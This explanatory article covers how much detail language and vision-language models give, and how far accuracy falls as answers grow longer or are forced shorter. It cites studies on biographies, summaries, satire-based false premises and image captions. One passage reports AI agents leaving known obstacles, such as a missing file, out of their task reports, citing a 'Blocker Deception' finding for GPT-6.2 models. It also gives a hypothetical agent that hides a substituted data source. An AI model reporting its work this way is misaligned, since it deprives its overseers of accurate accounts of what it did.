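# How much an AI should say: the trade-off between detail and faithfulness

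## Detail, faithfulness and the rule for when to stop

The trade-off between detail and faithfulness arises in designing and testing language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a question, a document or a picture. A longer answer can give the reader more information. But a model is more reliable on some parts of a subject than on others, and once its answer covers the reliable parts, most of what it can still add is doubtful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, describe the choice as one between highly factual answers that contain less and fuller answers that may be less accurate.

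A short answer to the question "Who was Paul Grice?" might be that he was a philosopher of language, born in Birmingham, England, in 1913, who taught at Oxford and later at Berkeley. A longer answer might add that he served in the Royal Navy, played chess at a very high level and won the Oxfordshire chess championship. Every detail in both answers agrees with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) except the championship, which is invented for this example. Few readers would question it, because it fits with his skill at chess.

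Real models produce details of this kind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when the company asked a widely used chatbot for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. People commonly call such output hallucination, which OpenAI defines as a plausible but false statement.

Researchers measure the difference between the two answers about Grice by first splitting them into claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information a reader can check by itself. Some papers call these "atomic facts", and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) calls them "verifiable claims". The short answer has five claims (his field, birthplace, birth year and two universities) and the longer one has eight. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that have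 support. All five claims in the short answer have support, but only seven of the eight in the longer one do, so precision falls from 100% to 87.5%. Coverage is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that actually appear in the answer. If a good short biography of Grice should contain ten particular facts, including the seven true ones here, coverage rises from 50% to 70%. The longer answer is more informative but less precise, and neither percentage alone is enough to judge which answer is better.

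A claim is supported if the source, image or evidence consulted confirms it. An unsupported claim can still be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news text which reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary says the approval came in 2021, that claim is unsupported because it contradicts the text. If a summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that claim is also unsupported, because the text doesn't mention the trials, but it may well be true.

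Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer claims only what is supported by what it should be based on, whether a document, an image or the facts of the world. Faithfulness to the facts of the world is usually called factuality. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" only for supplied sources, but the wider sense is more useful for questions that come without a document, like the one about Grice.

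Besides asserting or dropping a doubtful claim, a model can hedge by saying how doubtful it is ("he may have won a county championship"), make the claim less specific ("he did well at chess"), or abstain, which means declining to answer ("I don't know"). Choosing sensibly among these requires calibration, a match between the model's confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, claims held at 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time.

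### Grice on saying enough and having evidence

Grice (1975) gave the problem its first clear statement in *Logic and Conversation*, which set out maxims that people in a cooperative conversation can expect one another to follow. He put "Make your contribution as informative as is required" under Quantity and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence" under Quality. He also listed a maxim against saying more than is required, but doubted that it was needed, because saying too much might only waste time and the demand to be relevant might already exclude it.

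A speaker who knows enough can satisfy both Quantity and Quality, but the two conflict when the speaker lacks evidence for the detail the listener needs. Grice called this a clash. In his example, A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. When A asks where C lives, B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows this is too vague to plan a route, but stops at the region because naming a town would mean asserting something without evidence. A can infer that B does not know the town.

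A's inference helps explain why invented detail does harm. A listener who takes a vague answer to mean that the speaker doesn't know more will also assume that a precise answer is based on knowledge. If B had named a town at random, A would have had good reason to drive there. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

Grice gave more weight to Quality. He thought a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false, and he considered the view that the other maxims apply only once a speaker meets the demand for truthfulness. But he never said how much evidence is adequate, so the maxim provides no numerical threshold for deciding how long an answer should be. Taken strictly, it would rule out almost all useful talk, because speakers are rarely certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later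 critics complained that the maxims are too loosely worked out to explain much of what hearers infer beyond the literal words, and others tried to derive the maxims from a more general principle of relevance.

### The stopping threshold

Elementary decision theory supplies one. Suppose a true claim is worth v to the reader, a false claim costs c, and leaving the claim out is worth nothing either way. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected value of making it is

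pv − (1 − p)c

This is positive when pv is larger than (1 − p)c. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(v + c) > c, and so

p > c / (v + c)

The fraction on the right is the stopping threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of c to v. If an error is as bad as a true claim is good, the threshold is 0.5. If an error is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, derive the same fraction for deciding which steps of a model's reasoning should reach its final answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should refuse to classify. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version for medicine, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected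 utility.

Suppose a model could make six claims about a person, with probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 of being true. With v = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, and a claim with probability p adds p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, to the expected score.

| Claim | Probability of being true | Adds to expected score | Expected score so far | Average precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
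| 1 | 0.98 | +0.92 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.95 | +0.80 | 1.72 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.90 | +0.60 | 2.32 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 2.52 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.92 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.40 | −1.40 | 0.52 | 77% |

The best answer stops after four claims, with an expected score of 2.52. Making all six claims lowers the expected score to 0.52, about a fifth of the maximum.

The decision to stop should depend on the probability that the next claim is correct, which has dropped to 0.60 by the fifth claim. People go wrong by using the average in the last column instead. The four good claims keep that average at 77% even after the two bad ones are included, so a developer who let the model continue while average precision stayed above the 75% threshold would get all six claims.

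The correct length of an answer depends on how heavily someone chooses to weigh errors, so different values of c give different answers from the same knowledge. Gong and colleagues contrast medical and legal work, which calls for caution, with brainstorming, where readers often prefer richer content at some factual risk. If a brainstormer sets c to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the fifth claim is included, whereas if a lawyer sets it to 12, the threshold is about 0.92 and only two claims are included.

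### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treats p as known, but a model has only estimates. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this assumption explicit for Chow's rule, which solves the problem only if the true probabilities are known. Luo and colleagues show that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, applying the threshold to the estimates loses at most (v + c)ε per claim. With v = 1 and c = 3, estimates that are off by up to 0.05 lose at most 0.20 per claim. The loss is limited because a small error changes the decision only for claims close to the threshold, where the choice makes little difference.

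Large errors in a model's confidence can lead to large losses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to state their confidence in their answers to HLE, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, gave an average confidence of 0.89, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual rate of being right was about 0.50. With an error of that size, the bound gives a possible loss of 2 points per claim, twice what a true claim is worth. HLE is an extreme case because its questions are at the edge of what models can do, but that is also where the decision to stop matters most. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, stating the penalty in a test's instructions gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being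 right.

The rule also adds up the claims as if each had its own separate value, but the value of one claim often depends on the others. A second claim that repeats most of the first is worth less than v, and a false birth year can spoil a true statement about someone's age at death. Some readers also care mainly about whether an answer contains any error. If the six claims in the table are independent, the four-claim answer has a 67% chance of being free of error and the six-claim answer has a 16% chance. A reader who would discard the whole answer over one mistake should want fewer claims than the threshold allows.

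Finally, the example treats every error as equally bad. A wrong drug dose is plainly worse than a wrong middle name, so each claim should have its own v and c, and therefore its own threshold. Omissions differ too. Leaving a patient's allergy out of a medical summary can do serious harm, so v for that claim should include the harm that mentioning it prevents. If that raises v from 1 to 3 while c stays at 3, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a claim held with 0.60 confidence belongs in the answer, preferably with a hedge. Designers of scores for long answers have to work out how to set these values for a whole answer.

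### How training shapes where a model stops

Few developers set v and c for a model directly. Where it stops depends mostly on its training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages and code, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as maximizing the sum of log P(next token | all tokens before it). Supervised fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on a smaller collection of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Preference training comes next. In one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then moves the language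 model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Another form, direct preference optimization, takes less compute and uses the pairs without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) judges that preference training shapes taste well but correctness poorly. For tasks with a checkable result, developers can reward the result itself.

In the reward stage, training typically maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before that stage. False claims are penalized only if the developers build that penalty into the reward. Next-word prediction alone does not supply one, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word pretraining already creates statistical pressure towards hallucination. If the reward goes up with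 every added detail and never goes down for a false one, c is effectively zero. The threshold is then zero too, and the best policy under that reward is to make all six claims.

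## Asking for longer answers and asking for shorter ones

Asking for a certain number of words also determines where a model stops, regardless of how likely its next claim is to be true. Someone who asks for 500 words about a little-known judge will usually get about 500, even if the model has only enough reliable facts for 100.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how much accuracy falls as answers get longer. They had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o write about 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and about 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject, only the requested length changed, from about 100 words to about 500 in steps of 100. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for support on a Wikipedia page, then in Google results if Wikipedia had none.

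In the biographies, 94.5% of claims had support at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

### How reliable the added words are

A drop of four points understates how much weaker the extra material is, because the reliable opening still counts towards the average of the longer answer. Some arithmetic gives a rough figure for the added words alone. Suppose that 100 words hold n claims and that claims grow in step with words. A 500-word biography then has 5n claims, of which 0.905 × 5n = 4.525n have support. Suppose also that its first 100 words are the same as the 100-word biography, so that they contribute 0.945n supported claims. The other 400 words have 4n claims and 3.58n supported ones, which gives

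3.58n / 4n = 89.5%

About one in ten of the added claims is unsupported, compared with one in eighteen in the short biography. The longer answer is five times as long but has more than eight times as many unsupported claims. Repeating the calculation for shorter stretches shows where the rate changes.

| Part of the biography | Estimated precision |
|---|---|
| Words 1 to 100 | 94.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 89.9% |
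| Words 201 to 500 | 89.4% |

Precision drops just after the first 100 words and then hardly changes. This is plausible, since biographies tend to open with the person's nationality, profession and best-known work, which many sources repeat.

Whether the extra 400 words are worth having depends on the stopping threshold. If 89.5% of the added claims are true, the average one is worth making as long as an error does less than about 8.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. The long biography is probably better for a casual reader, but perhaps not for an obituary editor. However, the added claims include some the model is nearly certain of and others that are guesses, and setting a word count doesn't separate them.

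Neither assumption holds exactly. GPT-4o writes each biography afresh, so a long one doesn't just continue the short one. Its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says he became chief justice of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. The 200-word version changes the date to 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong. Here, asking for more words introduced an error into a fact that the short answer had right. If that happens often, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the opening, and the added words are somewhat more than 89.5% accurate.

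The checker's errors also make the result less certain. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, so its error rate is larger than the four-point fall. Errors that were equally common at every length would not change the trend. But true details about obscure people are harder to find online, and longer biographies probably contain more of them, so some of the measured fall may come from the checker failing to confirm true claims.

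### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. One is error propagation. A model writes each word on the basis of the words before it, so an early mistake might lead to later ones. To look for this, they turned each answer into a series x, with 1 for an unsupported claim and 0 for a supported one, and calculated how strongly claims k places apart go together:

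r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the series. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. In an answer where 9% of claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that the claim after an error is wrong about 18% of the time and the claim after a correct one about 8%. Errors therefore come in small clusters, though some of the clustering may come from splitting the answer into claims, since one invented film can yield both a false title and a false release date. The effect fades too quickly to lower the accuracy of a whole biography.

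They also planted errors in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from both versions. In their example, the original opening gives Harrison Ford's correct birth date, 13 July 1942, and the altered one gives 14 July 1943. Across all the biographies, the alterations cut the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision was 92.0% after an original opening and 91.5% after an altered one, and precision for everything after the first sentence was slightly higher after an altered opening (91.2% against 90.8%). This is good evidence that a wrong detail at the start does little harm later. But little else in a life depends on an exact birth date, so these results don't show how much harm a more basic error would do. If a model confused two people with the same name, for example, the rest of the biography could be badly wrong.

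Zhao and colleagues tested another explanation, that accuracy falls because the model has more text to take into account, and found that a few hundred words of earlier text made no real difference. They asked for biographies in two parts and checked only the second, a "Career" section fixed at about 200 words. As the "Early life" section before it grew from 100 to around 400 words, the career section's precision went from 92.5% to 92.3%. With "Personal life" as the first section instead, it went from 92.5% to 92.8%.

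The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of reliable facts. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split evenly between two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For every pair of topics, precision was lower when each answer stayed on one topic, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, it was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Total length can't account for the gap because it was the same throughout, but the model had to go further into each topic when it wrote about only one.

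This also helps explain why the estimates in the table level off, since a general biography can move from childhood to career to family before exhausting any of them. The choice of topic seems to matter even more than the depth. Early life and personal life together reached only 85.4% at 200 words each, while 200 words on a career reached about 92.5%. A user who wants a long and accurate biography would do better to ask for one that covers many topics than for a full account of someone's childhood.

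The support for exhaustion is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4o to measure its confidence in each claim. They also tested only one model. A model that has learned more about each person should be able to write more before precision falls, and one that searches the web can use the pages it finds where its recall is weak. Another might answer a request for 500 words with a note that it lacks the material. The 90.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, since any model will recall some facts more reliably than others.

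In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 newer models for information about his own life and judged their answers by what he knows of himself. This avoids the problem of true details that no website records. The same design would suit a test of answer length.

### Errors at the end of long summaries

Errors also concentrate near the end of a model's summary of a document, even though the model doesn't have to rely on memory. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The longest summaries were 1,600 to 2,000 words. A separate model gave each claim a rating from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implied it, and Yang and colleagues averaged the ratings for each fifth of the summary.

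When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, summarised the longest articles, the first fifth of the summary scored 0.76 and the last fifth 0.61. Across all article lengths, the last fifth scored 0.03 to 0.12 below the average of the other four. The model's summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports showed the same pattern. Two of the other models also declined towards the end. Mistral 7B was the exception, and its last fifth was sometimes its best.

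Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries people had written. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. So the decline isn't built into the task, as it might be if summaries simply put the main points first and left the awkward details for the end. But a comparison on news articles may not hold for a 2,000-word summary of a long report.

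They favor an explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As a summary grows, the model may rely more on its own text and less on the document, as earlier studies had proposed for image descriptions. In Llama, the final sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first and middle sentences. Mistral, which lacked the late decline, spread its attention evenly. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but it is only a correlation in two models.

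The scoring may also explain some of the decline. It compares each claim with passages of the source one at a time and keeps the best match. A sentence that draws a fair conclusion from several passages could score badly because no single passage implies it, and such sentences tend to come last.

These results are compatible with the steady results for the "Career" sections. GPT-4o wrote those sections after at most a few hundred words, and they didn't have to match a source document. Yang's summaries could be several times longer, and they had to agree with a source that was further back in the context with each new sentence.

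Yang and colleagues got the best results by dividing the document into chunks, summarizing each one and merging the summaries. On articles of 7,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and narrowed the gap between it and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. Another method, which adjusts the choice of words to favour the source, raised the score for the first fifth but left the last at 0.64. This fits poorly with the attention explanation, because a method designed to strengthen the document's influence should help most where that influence is weakest. Chunking should help under either explanation, because the model starts each part of the summary with new source text nearby.

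### Instructions to be brief

Asking for shorter answers can make them less safe, even if added words are less reliable. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found this for one kind of question. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, turned stories from satirical websites such as The Onion into serious-sounding questions. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri, and invented a code name and a secret agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

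Each of 17 models answered about 430 such questions with neutral instructions, or none, and about 446 with instructions to be concise, such as "in a few words" or "briefly". Three of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged, by majority vote, whether each answer passed off the satire as fact. Eleven of the 17 did significantly worse when told to be brief, after a correction for the number of tests, and the largest drop was about 20 points. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* reports from Giskard's chart that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% of questions handled safely to 64%. GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%.

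In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) argues that this happens because a model told to be brief has no room for a good rebuttal, which has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. The model can either invent a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were told to accept a reply in which the model says it is not aware of such an event. "I'm not aware of any such plan" is seven words and would have passed. The request for brevity probably also changes what kind of reply seems to fit. When someone asks "which country" and wants a few words, the natural reply is the name of a country.

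If the problem is a lack of space, a limit of 50 words should restore most of the lost resistance. If the problem is the expected form of the reply, telling the model that a question may contain a mistake could restore it, even with answers just as short. Le Jeune and colleagues changed only whether and how they asked for brevity, so their results fit both explanations.

Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant effect, so the drop isn't inevitable. But a model that already fails many of these questions has less room to get worse, so a flat result doesn't necessarily mean strong resistance. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Those models might detect the false premise in their working and still give a brief answer, but the Phare results can't show whether they do.

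### When shorter working helps

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports that length limits can also raise accuracy on questions with one correct answer. He ran 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading, and found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did better than much larger ones. He then gave those problems to three small models and four large ones, with and without a length limit. The limit was under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading questions.

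The length limit cut the large models' median reply from 197 tokens to 78. Their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. The small models' lead of 13.1 points on the mathematics problems became a deficit of 7.7, and their lead of 27.3 on the harder science problems became a deficit of 15.9. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and so miss questions they could have answered correctly. Accuracy dropped when he asked for the answer alone, so some working helps.

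The 26-point gain almost certainly overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them and small ones well. Some of that pattern will be an accident of the original prompt, so any new wording would let the large models recover a few problems and make the small ones lose a few. Both groups moved in those directions. Testing a different prompt with no length limit would show how much of the gain comes from brevity, and testing the other 1,370 problems would show whether large models gain overall. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to elaborate.

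The results on reading questions also count against his explanation. He sorted a sample of the large models' failures by hand and attributed 82% of those on reading questions to excessive reasoning, the highest share for any kind of problem. Yet the limit did not narrow the gap on these questions, which went from 23.5 points to 24.3. He suggests that they need elaboration because the model has to connect several sentences. That may be right, but it would mean that long reasoning did not cause those failures.

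A narrower finding still holds. On some problems, a large model's reasoning can lead it away from a correct answer, and a tighter length limit can prevent this.

### What a length limit leaves out

The experiments give different results on length because the extra words serve different purposes. In the biographies, each new sentence adds facts that the model is less likely to get right. In Hakim's problems, the extra words are intermediate reasoning, and the reader gets a single answer at any length. In the Phare questions, an answer should above all point out that the premise is false, which the model can often do. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled 84% of the questions safely when not asked to be brief.

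Unlike a word limit, the stopping rule accounts for these differences, because its threshold falls as a claim becomes more valuable. Suppose that an error loses 3 points, an ordinary correct detail earns 1, and a correction that stops the reader from believing in a secret Franco-Italian agreement earns 5. The threshold is 0.75 for the detail and 0.375 for the correction. If a model assigns a 70% probability to each being true, it should include the correction, with a hedge, and leave out the detail. An instruction to be brief can lead it to keep the detail and drop the correction instead.

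An answer can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true. Suppose an AI agent is asked to update a sales forecast from three spreadsheets, finds one missing, and uses last year's figures instead. If it reports, "I updated the forecast and saved it to the shared folder," both claims are true and precision is 100%. But the manager will reasonably assume the agent used all three spreadsheets, just as Grice's traveller would assume that someone who gives a precise address knows it.

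OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a failure of this type in two new models that carry out long tasks. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the report as finding that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles" but performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

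This case differs from the biographies because the omitted information is "known". A model that has just failed to open a file doesn't need to guess whether the file was missing. That claim is nearly certain and very useful to the reader, so it clears any sensible threshold for inclusion, and a report without it leaves out too much. OpenAI also says that both models do demanding work with fewer output tokens than before, but blaming the omissions on that would be a guess, since a long report can fail to mention a missing file as easily as a short one.

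Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

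## Image descriptions and the decision to end them

When nobody asks for a particular length, a model's training determines where its answer ends. Researchers have studied this closely in vision-language models, which take a picture along with text and can describe the picture. Descriptions are useful for this research because all the evidence is in the picture, so a sighted reader can check each claim against it.

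A vision-language model converts an image into tokens, places them before the text, and then predicts one token at a time, like other language models. It ends the description by choosing an end-of-sequence token. In practice, it rarely chooses this token except after a full stop. If a model has written five sentences about a kitchen and gives the end token a probability of 0.3, it will usually start a sixth, even if it can't make out anything else in the room.

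Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that training on very detailed descriptions makes models stop too late. LLaVA, a widely used open model, learned from long paragraphs that a language model compiled from several sources of information about each picture. These paragraphs can mention small or easily confused objects that LLaVA can't identify.

Suppose a training example describes a photo of a kitchen in eight sentences, but the model can see nothing more to describe after five. It gives the end token a probability of 0.6 at that point, but the example continues with a sixth sentence. The gradient of the usual next-token loss with respect to the end token's score equals the token's probability, here 0.6. Training therefore lowers the score, and the higher the probability of stopping, the stronger the push. After many such examples, the model writes a sixth sentence too, and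 may fill it with things that kitchens usually contain, whether or not they are in the photo.

### Counting invented objects

The usual measure of such errors is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It compares the objects in a description with the objects that people have labelled or mentioned for the same picture:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are absent / all mentioned objects

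One example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*", for a picture with no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is absent, so its CHAIR score is 0.33. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard metric that rewards overlap with human captions, while the correct caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored only 0.54.

CHAIR is one minus precision, with each mentioned object counted as a claim. It covers only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and doesn't measure errors in color, number or position. Most studies also report recall, which is the share of the objects in the picture that the description mentions. They also report a second version of CHAIR, which is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. This second version rises with length even if the model's accuracy stays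 the same. If one in twenty mentioned objects is absent from the picture and errors are independent, 14% of descriptions with three objects contain an invented object, compared with 46% of descriptions with twelve.

In 2023, Zhou, Cui and colleagues reported in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that invented objects cluster towards the end of descriptions. They suggested that early mistakes and growing uncertainty cause these later errors. Zhao and colleagues had looked for similar error propagation in biographies and found it to be weak. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that models also tend to mention smaller objects later in a description. Small objects are hard to identify wherever they are mentioned, so the clustering doesn't show that earlier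 mistakes cause later ones.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, when writing a description, models usually gave invented objects a lower probability than real ones. So a model has some information about which objects are doubtful, even if it doesn't use it to stop.

### Letting the model stop sooner

Yue and colleagues tested whether the end token depends on the model's input. On 500 of LLaVA's training descriptions, they measured how strongly each part of the input influenced the next prediction of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. For an ordinary word near the end, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier sentences together, but for the end token, the earlier sentences mattered far more. This would make sense if the model's prediction of the end token depended on whether the whole description was complete.

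The next experiments changed the input while keeping the text the same length. Covering the picture with noise made the end token more likely. Adding a second picture beside the first, or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description, made it less likely. A model that only counted tokens would not respond this way. These results are good evidence that LLaVA compares its text with the image, but they don't show that it would stop at the best place without training on the end token.

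Their first remedy, selective supervision, changes the training loss. Wherever the example continues, they leave the end token out of the calculation:

P(word) = exp(z_word) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token except the end token

Here z is the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Because the end token is no longer in the sum, the model can learn to predict the next word without lowering the end token's score. Where the example ends, training works as usual and makes the end token more likely.

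After one pass through LLaVA's 150,000 training examples with this loss, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were 24% shorter. CHAIR fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and recall fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. The same training with the ordinary loss produced no lasting improvement. Cutting descriptions off early or favoring short ones as the model wrote also reduced invented objects, but either reduced them less or lowered recall more.

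Nothing in the new loss directly discourages stopping, so the change only pushes the model towards stopping earlier. When Yue and colleagues used it to train the original LLaVA from an earlier stage for three passes, recall was 55.9%, compared with 64.8% under the ordinary loss. An equal mix of the two losses raised recall only to 57.5%.

Their second remedy keeps the ordinary loss and removes training examples that discourage stopping. They scored each example by weighing how much it would lower the end token's probability before the end of the description against how much it would raise it at the end. Removing the 20% that discouraged stopping most reduced the original LLaVA's CHAIR from 13.8% to 10.6% and the share of descriptions with an invention from 35.4% to 27.0%, but recall also fell, from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the 20% that discouraged stopping least made its descriptions 74%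 longer and raised the share with an invention to 46.6%. This second removal shortened the average training example by only 1%, so example length alone can't explain the effect.

The filtering results are rather noisy, however. Removing 10% of the examples barely helped, and removing 30% worked less well than removing 20%. Removing a random 20% lowered CHAIR by 2.0 points and recall by 2.9, so some of the apparent effect of filtering could be variation between training runs.

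A rough calculation shows when the lost recall is worth it. Suppose the test pictures contain 100 objects. Before selective supervision, LLaVA-1.5 mentions 77.1 of them, and 15.4% of its mentions are wrong, so it makes 77.1 / 0.846 = 91.1 mentions in all. After selective supervision, it makes 74.3 / 0.887 = 83.8. It has dropped 7.4 mentions, of which 2.8 (38%) were correct. By the stopping rule, dropping them is right if an error does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct mention does good. For filtering, the same calculation shows that 64% of the dropped mentions were correct, so an error would have to do at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct mention does good.

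### Making the model continue

Models can also stop too soon. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied Google's PaliGemma and two versions of another model, BLIP-2. All had been trained on COCO's short captions and wrote about ten words per picture. To get longer captions, the researchers had each model write its own captions, then trained it to give a lower probability to the end token that had finished each one. They used no detailed examples and no reward for particular content.

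The captions became roughly two to four times as long. PaliGemma had described one picture as "Two young children hugging each other in front of a Christmas tree". After training, it added that the tree stood in front of a house with lights on it, which agrees with the human description. Forbidding the end token without any training gave much worse results. PaliGemma repeated itself and switched to capital letters to say that there was a picture of a boy and a girl.

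The longer captions also contained more invented details. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the previous section's calculation to the objects that each method added or removed.

| Model and change | Recall | CHAIR | Estimated share of affected mentions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, selective supervision | 77.1% → 74.3% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 38% of those removed |
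| LLaVA, filtered training data | 64.8% → 58.9% | 13.8% → 10.6% | 64% of those removed |
| BLIP-2 (OPT version), end token suppressed | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% | 81% of those added |
| BLIP-2 (T5 version), end token suppressed | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% | 82% of those added |
| PaliGemma, end token suppressed | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% | 87% of those added |

The estimates are approximate, because the two measures may count repeated objects differently. Still, they explain why one group of researchers could improve descriptions by making the end token more likely and another by making it less likely. If an error counts three times as much as a correct object, the threshold is 0.75. At that threshold, LLaVA mentioned many objects that fell below it, while BLIP-2 and PaliGemma left out many that were above it. For a reader with a threshold of 0.9, the original short captions would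 be better.

CHAIR also misses inventions outside its 80 kinds of object. ALOHa has no fixed list of objects, and higher scores on it mean fewer inventions. All three models got worse on this measure. The first version of BLIP-2, for example, fell from 0.556 to 0.405. That is close to the 0.429 of TinyLLaVA, a small model trained to write detailed descriptions, so suppressing the end token seems to have caused about as much invention as training on detailed examples does.

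### Whether detail has to bring invention

Feng and colleagues set out both sides of a dispute about whether more detail always means more inventions. Two arguments that it does are that inventions cluster near the end of a description and that a model's earlier words can distort what it says next. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 writes a first sentence that includes the word "several", then counts five people in the picture. When Feng and colleagues hid that sentence from the model, its most likely count fell to four.

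On the other side, they found that CHAIR exaggerates the problem. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO pictures, checked the objects that CHAIR counted as invented, and judged that more than 55% were wrongly counted. Some of these errors came from misreading the text. CHAIR can count a passenger when the description mentions a "passenger seat", an orange when it mentions "orange juice", and a car when it says there are no cars. Other errors came from gaps in the human captions, which often leave out things like a laptop's keyboard or a distant traffic light. Both kinds of error become more common as descriptions get more detailed, so CHAIR is least reliable for long descriptions, which matter most in this dispute.

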